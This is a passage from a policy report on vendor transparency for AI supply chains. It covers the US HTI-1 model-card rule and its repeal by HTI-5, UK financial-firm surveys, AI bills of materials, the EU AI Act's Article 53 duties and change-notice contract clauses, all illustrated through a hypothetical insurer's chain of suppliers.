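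That leaves her with EU discrimination law, mainly a claim against the hotel. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the hotel has to prove there was none, whichever component produced the score. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of Galina Meister, another rejected applicant, that an employer's refusal to give any information can be one of those facts. It is less clear what happens when an employer is willing to explain but can't because its vendor never told it how the scoring worked.

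## Hospital software: rules that require vendors to say what is inside

Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required companies that sell patient-record software to describe the predictive tools inside it. This puts American hospitals in a better position than employers, who can do little if a vendor won't explain a score. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

### The 31 source attributes

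The rule, HTI-1, comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. ONC runs the programme that certifies patient-record software, and hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes HTI-1 as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The rule covers tools such as alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital.

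For each tool, the vendor must supply 31 "source attributes", which ONC collectively calls a model card. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists them in groups.

| Group | Attributes | What the vendor describes |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded its development, what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
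| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits |
| Development data | 4 | Which patients the data covers, which personal characteristics the tool uses |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on other data, where and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness results, any studies of patient outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often anyone rechecks the tool, any results from local data |
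| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects it |

Vendors also have to manage the risks of these tools and keep the attributes up to date, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*.

This is much more than the insurer knows about its claim summaries. But the 31 attributes don't include the version of the model now running, the base model underneath it or the system prompt. The list seems to have been written for risk scores, where one company trains one model on patient records. A vendor whose tool runs on another company's language model could fill in every attribute without naming that model.

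### Tools from third parties

Under HTI-1, the disclosure requirement depends on who supplies the tool. A vendor must provide the attributes for any tool it includes in its certified product, even one developed by another company, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. Tools supplied by the hospital itself or by a separate technology company are exempt, according to ONC's *DSI Criterion Resource Guide* (2024). A hospital therefore gets a model card for a start-up's sepsis alert if the alert comes with the record software, but if the hospital buys the same alert from the start-up and connects it to the record itself, the rule does not require the start-up to disclose anything.

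The rule therefore reaches one company past the first vendor. A record vendor that includes the start-up's alert has to get the facts from the start-up, and has good reason to demand them in its contract. But if the start-up rents its model from another company, the record vendor can pass on only what the start-up knows and is willing to share.

Missing information can also be hard to spot. ONC proposed requiring the software to show clearly when attributes from other parties were unavailable, but did not finalise that requirement, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

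### The decision to remove the requirement

At the end of 2025, ONC proposed removing the model cards in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* summarises the proposal, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14. The final rule still abolishes the model cards and the risk-management duty that went with them.

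Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, gives ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance work discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When it proposed the rule, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

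The health department puts the savings at $1.55 billion, but that covers all of HTI-5 and every future year. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the annual figure as $108.1 million, discounted at 7%. A saving of that size every year forever is worth

108.1 / 0.07 ≈ 1,544 million dollars today.

The model cards account for an unknown part of it.

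Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than clinicians. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health record vendors, welcomed several of ONC's changes in its first statement but did not mention the cards.

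The objection about readers seems right. A model card may be worth having even if a purchasing committee reads it only once, so how often doctors open it is the wrong measure of its value. ONC's point about usefulness is also weaker than it sounds, because ONC proposed to drop the requirement less than a year after it took effect, which left little time for anyone to demonstrate a benefit to patients.

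Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and the model card supplied that information. From 28 December, hospitals must still make that effort, but the certification rules no longer require the record vendor to provide the information.

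### What a model card would not have caught

A well-known failure shows both the value and the limits of the cards. Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis alert model from Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital records software. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. When they compared patients with sepsis to patients without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score in 63% of pairs. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would get 50%. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

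A model card with Epic's own figures would have made the alert look good. The lines on external validation would have been more useful, because a hospital could have seen whether anyone independent had tested the model. Finding out how the alert performed in Michigan still required a test on patients there.

Nonalgorithmic makes a similar case for checking results, using a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed (84 − 62) / (100 − 62), or about 58%, of the cases the AI had not approved. The blog adds that the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. The attribute on the cards covers who funded a tool's development, not how its vendor gets paid, so the blog's suggestion that the cards existed to reveal this kind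 of fact is doubtful. The reversals came to light because Medicare had kept records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, could obtain through a lawsuit.

### What hospitals know about their tools

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 US hospitals, collected before the model cards were required. About 65% used AI or other predictive models, and 79% of those used models from their record vendor. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to test.

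In ONC's own figures for 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% the year before, and about four in five of those hospitals reported checking its accuracy. The two analyses may not be directly comparable. Both rely on what hospitals report about themselves, and a hospital that ran one test at installation can truthfully report that it tests its models.

These surveys mostly cover older kinds of predictive models, so they are a poor guide to how well hospitals understand the language models in their record software. They do suggest that the hospitals with the least money are the least able to test models themselves, and so could be harmed most if vendors stop explaining what is in their software.

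### The 2026 survey of UK financial firms

British financial regulators have asked firms more directly how well they understand the AI they use. In 2024, nearly half of firms admitted to only partial understanding, which seemed to be a particular problem among those relying on third parties, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published the next edition of the survey on 26 October 2026. 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

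| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |

High-materiality systems are those that matter most to the firm. The share of all AI systems that are both high-materiality and from third parties fell from about 5.6% (0.16 × 0.35) to 3.7% (0.07 × 0.53), because firms added so many minor systems. But the number of high-materiality systems rose, and third parties now supply most of them. The regulators warn that different firms answered each time and that the survey's scope changed, so the trends are rough.

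The clearest result in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) is that only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and assurance from the vendor. More than half found it hard to apply their usual rules for managing model risk to vendors' models. The 24% figure may overstate respondents' knowledge, since someone who knows the vendor well might not know about the companies behind it.

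### How a bill of materials describes a model

Firms that depend on vendors' assurances would benefit from having them in a standard form. Bills of materials already provide one for ordinary software, and two widely used formats now cover AI. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added sections for AI models and datasets in 2024, which can record a model's type, known limitations and training data. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023. It can also list a remote service, including its provider, network address and the kind of data sent. This matters for the insurer because the model behind its summaries is never on the insurer's own computers.

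Both formats let one list refer to another. The platform vendor could list its own parts and link to the summary vendor's list, which would link to the cloud company's, and so on up to the model developer's. An author can also mark a section as incomplete, so that readers don't assume it lists everything.

Governments have encouraged such lists more than they have required them. In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published draft minimum contents for software bills of materials, adding items such as a checksum and a licence for each component. The same year, G7 cybersecurity agencies set out a shared approach to lists for AI. In January 2026 the White House budget office ended the general requirement for federal software suppliers to vouch for their development practices, and left agencies to decide whether to request a bill of materials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require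 manufacturers to produce one from December 2027, but it only has to cover "top-level dependencies", which would have missed most of the packages affected by the Log4j flaw. Manufacturers also don't have to give the list to customers.

### A list for the insurer

Suppose that all four of the insurer's suppliers had cooperated in February and produced one linked list. (The version numbers are invented.)

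| Component | Entry | What the insurer still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Claims platform | Version 9.2, platform vendor | Its system prompt, and which policy clauses it attached to a file |
| Summary service | Remote service, summary vendor, address, receives medical files | Whether the service had changed since February |
| Router | Version 1.8, can choose either of two models | Which model it chose for the postal worker's file |
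| Small model | Version 2, used for short files | Whether it had handled any part of her claim |
| Fine-tune | Version 3.0, checksum, made from the base model below | That version 3.1 replaced it in March |
| Base model | Version 7, developer, licence | How much of its tested behaviour survived the fine-tuning |
| Filter | Version 1.1 | What it deleted from her summary |

The list would be valuable if the developer announced a serious flaw in version 7. The insurer could search the list for that version and know within minutes that it was exposed, which most organisations could not do with Log4j. The list would help much less with her refused claim, because it shows only what could have acted on the file, and finding out what did requires a record made at the time.

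A vendor could add its system prompts as components, with a checksum for each and none of the wording. The list would then reveal that a prompt had changed, provided somebody issued a new list. Keeping it current is the harder problem. At the invented pace used earlier, something in the chain changes about every ten days. If the suppliers reissue the list every *T* days, it is fully accurate for an average share of the time equal to

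(1 − e^(−T/10)) / (T/10).

The figure is about 11% with a new list every 90 days and about 32% with a new list every 30 days. Software could reissue the list automatically with every change, but every company in the chain would then have to connect its systems to its customers'.

### How complete such lists are

The lists are unreliable even for ordinary software. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran four popular list-making tools on 7,876 open-source projects and found that the tools left out dependencies and often disagreed about what the same project contained. Those tools could read the project's files, but when a model sits behind a remote endpoint, a tool might find only the address, and a person has to enter the other details about the model.

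People leave a lot out when they describe models voluntarily. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied more than 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Fewer than half of the models there had a card, though those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. The cards usually described the training, but the sections on limitations and evaluation were filled in much more rarely. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of commercial products that come with an AI bill of materials.

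A longer chain of suppliers also makes gaps more likely. If each of the insurer's four suppliers had an 80% chance of describing its own part fully, the chance of a complete list would be 0.8^4, or 41%.

### What the AI Act requires model makers to pass on

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, training data origins and how it fits with other software, and it must be good enough for those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models also promised to answer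 requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

In the insurer's chain, Article 53 would help the summary vendor, which builds the model into a product. The insurer only uses the product, so Article 53 gives it no right to see the documentation. The summary vendor also has no duty under Article 53 to pass the documentation on.

The article might also not cover the fine-tune. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Cursor's training for Composer 2 used about three times the compute behind its base model, which would put it far above that threshold. The cloud company's fine-tuning on medical and insurance documents probably used a tiny fraction, yet it turned "knee pain in 2019, resolved"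 into a pre-existing condition. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has made a substantially new model, but it doesn't reliably identify who has changed a model's answers.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from this documentation duty, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. A company that downloads an exempt model's weights may therefore have only the information the developer chose to publish.

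### Contracts that require notice of changes

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. Hospitals with enough bargaining power to get these terms would keep most of what HTI-1 provided, and a contract can also cover what HTI-1 left out.

Some developers already promise notice of certain changes. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Such a promise is made to direct customers and covers the retirement of a named model, so it would not have covered the misrouted Claude requests of August 2025 or a summary vendor's change to its prompt.

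A better clause would list the parts of the configuration it covers, require a dated notice when any of them changes, and let the customer stay on the old version temporarily where technically possible. Urgent security repairs would need an exception, with notice afterwards. At one change every ten days, the insurer would receive about 36 notices a year. If an adjuster spent four hours checking 25 summaries after each notice, the checks would take about 146 hours a year, far less than the 1,800 hours needed to repeat a full 300-file test each time.

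The clause also has to bind companies that the insurer has no contract with. Under EU privacy law, a company that handles personal data for a customer needs that customer's authorisation before using a subcontractor. If the authorisation is general, the company must announce any new subcontractor in time for the customer to object. It must also impose the same data protection duties on the subcontractor by contract. A change-notice clause could work the same way, with each supplier accepting the duty and imposing it on its own suppliers.

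If the cloud company gives 30 days' notice, and the summary vendor and the platform vendor each take a week to forward it, the insurer has 16 days left. The clause should therefore set a deadline for forwarding, such as two working days.

A clause that each supplier must pass upstream to its own suppliers is the only one of these remedies through which the insurer could have learned of the March fine-tune before it affected a claim. HTI-1 reached the record vendor and, at best, that vendor's own supplier. Article 53 applies from the top of the chain but stops before the deployer. A bill of materials can cover the whole chain, but it needs something like this clause to make suppliers write it and keep it current.

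The British survey is a reason for caution because most firms already rely on contracts and vendors' assurances, yet few know their third-party systems well. The contracts may not require the right information. Or the vendors may not have it, because a small summary vendor can't make a giant cloud company change its standard terms. Notices then stop at the cloud company, and everyone downstream has to guess what the software contains.

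Regulators can sometimes oversee a company that its customers can't bargain with. The UK Treasury has designated four providers, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical to the financial system, and British regulators were due to begin overseeing them directly in July 2026, Wraight reports. Banks and insurers don't have to negotiate for this oversight. But the regime concerns whether the services keep running, so it may not cover a cloud company's decision to replace a fine-tuned model if the service stays up.
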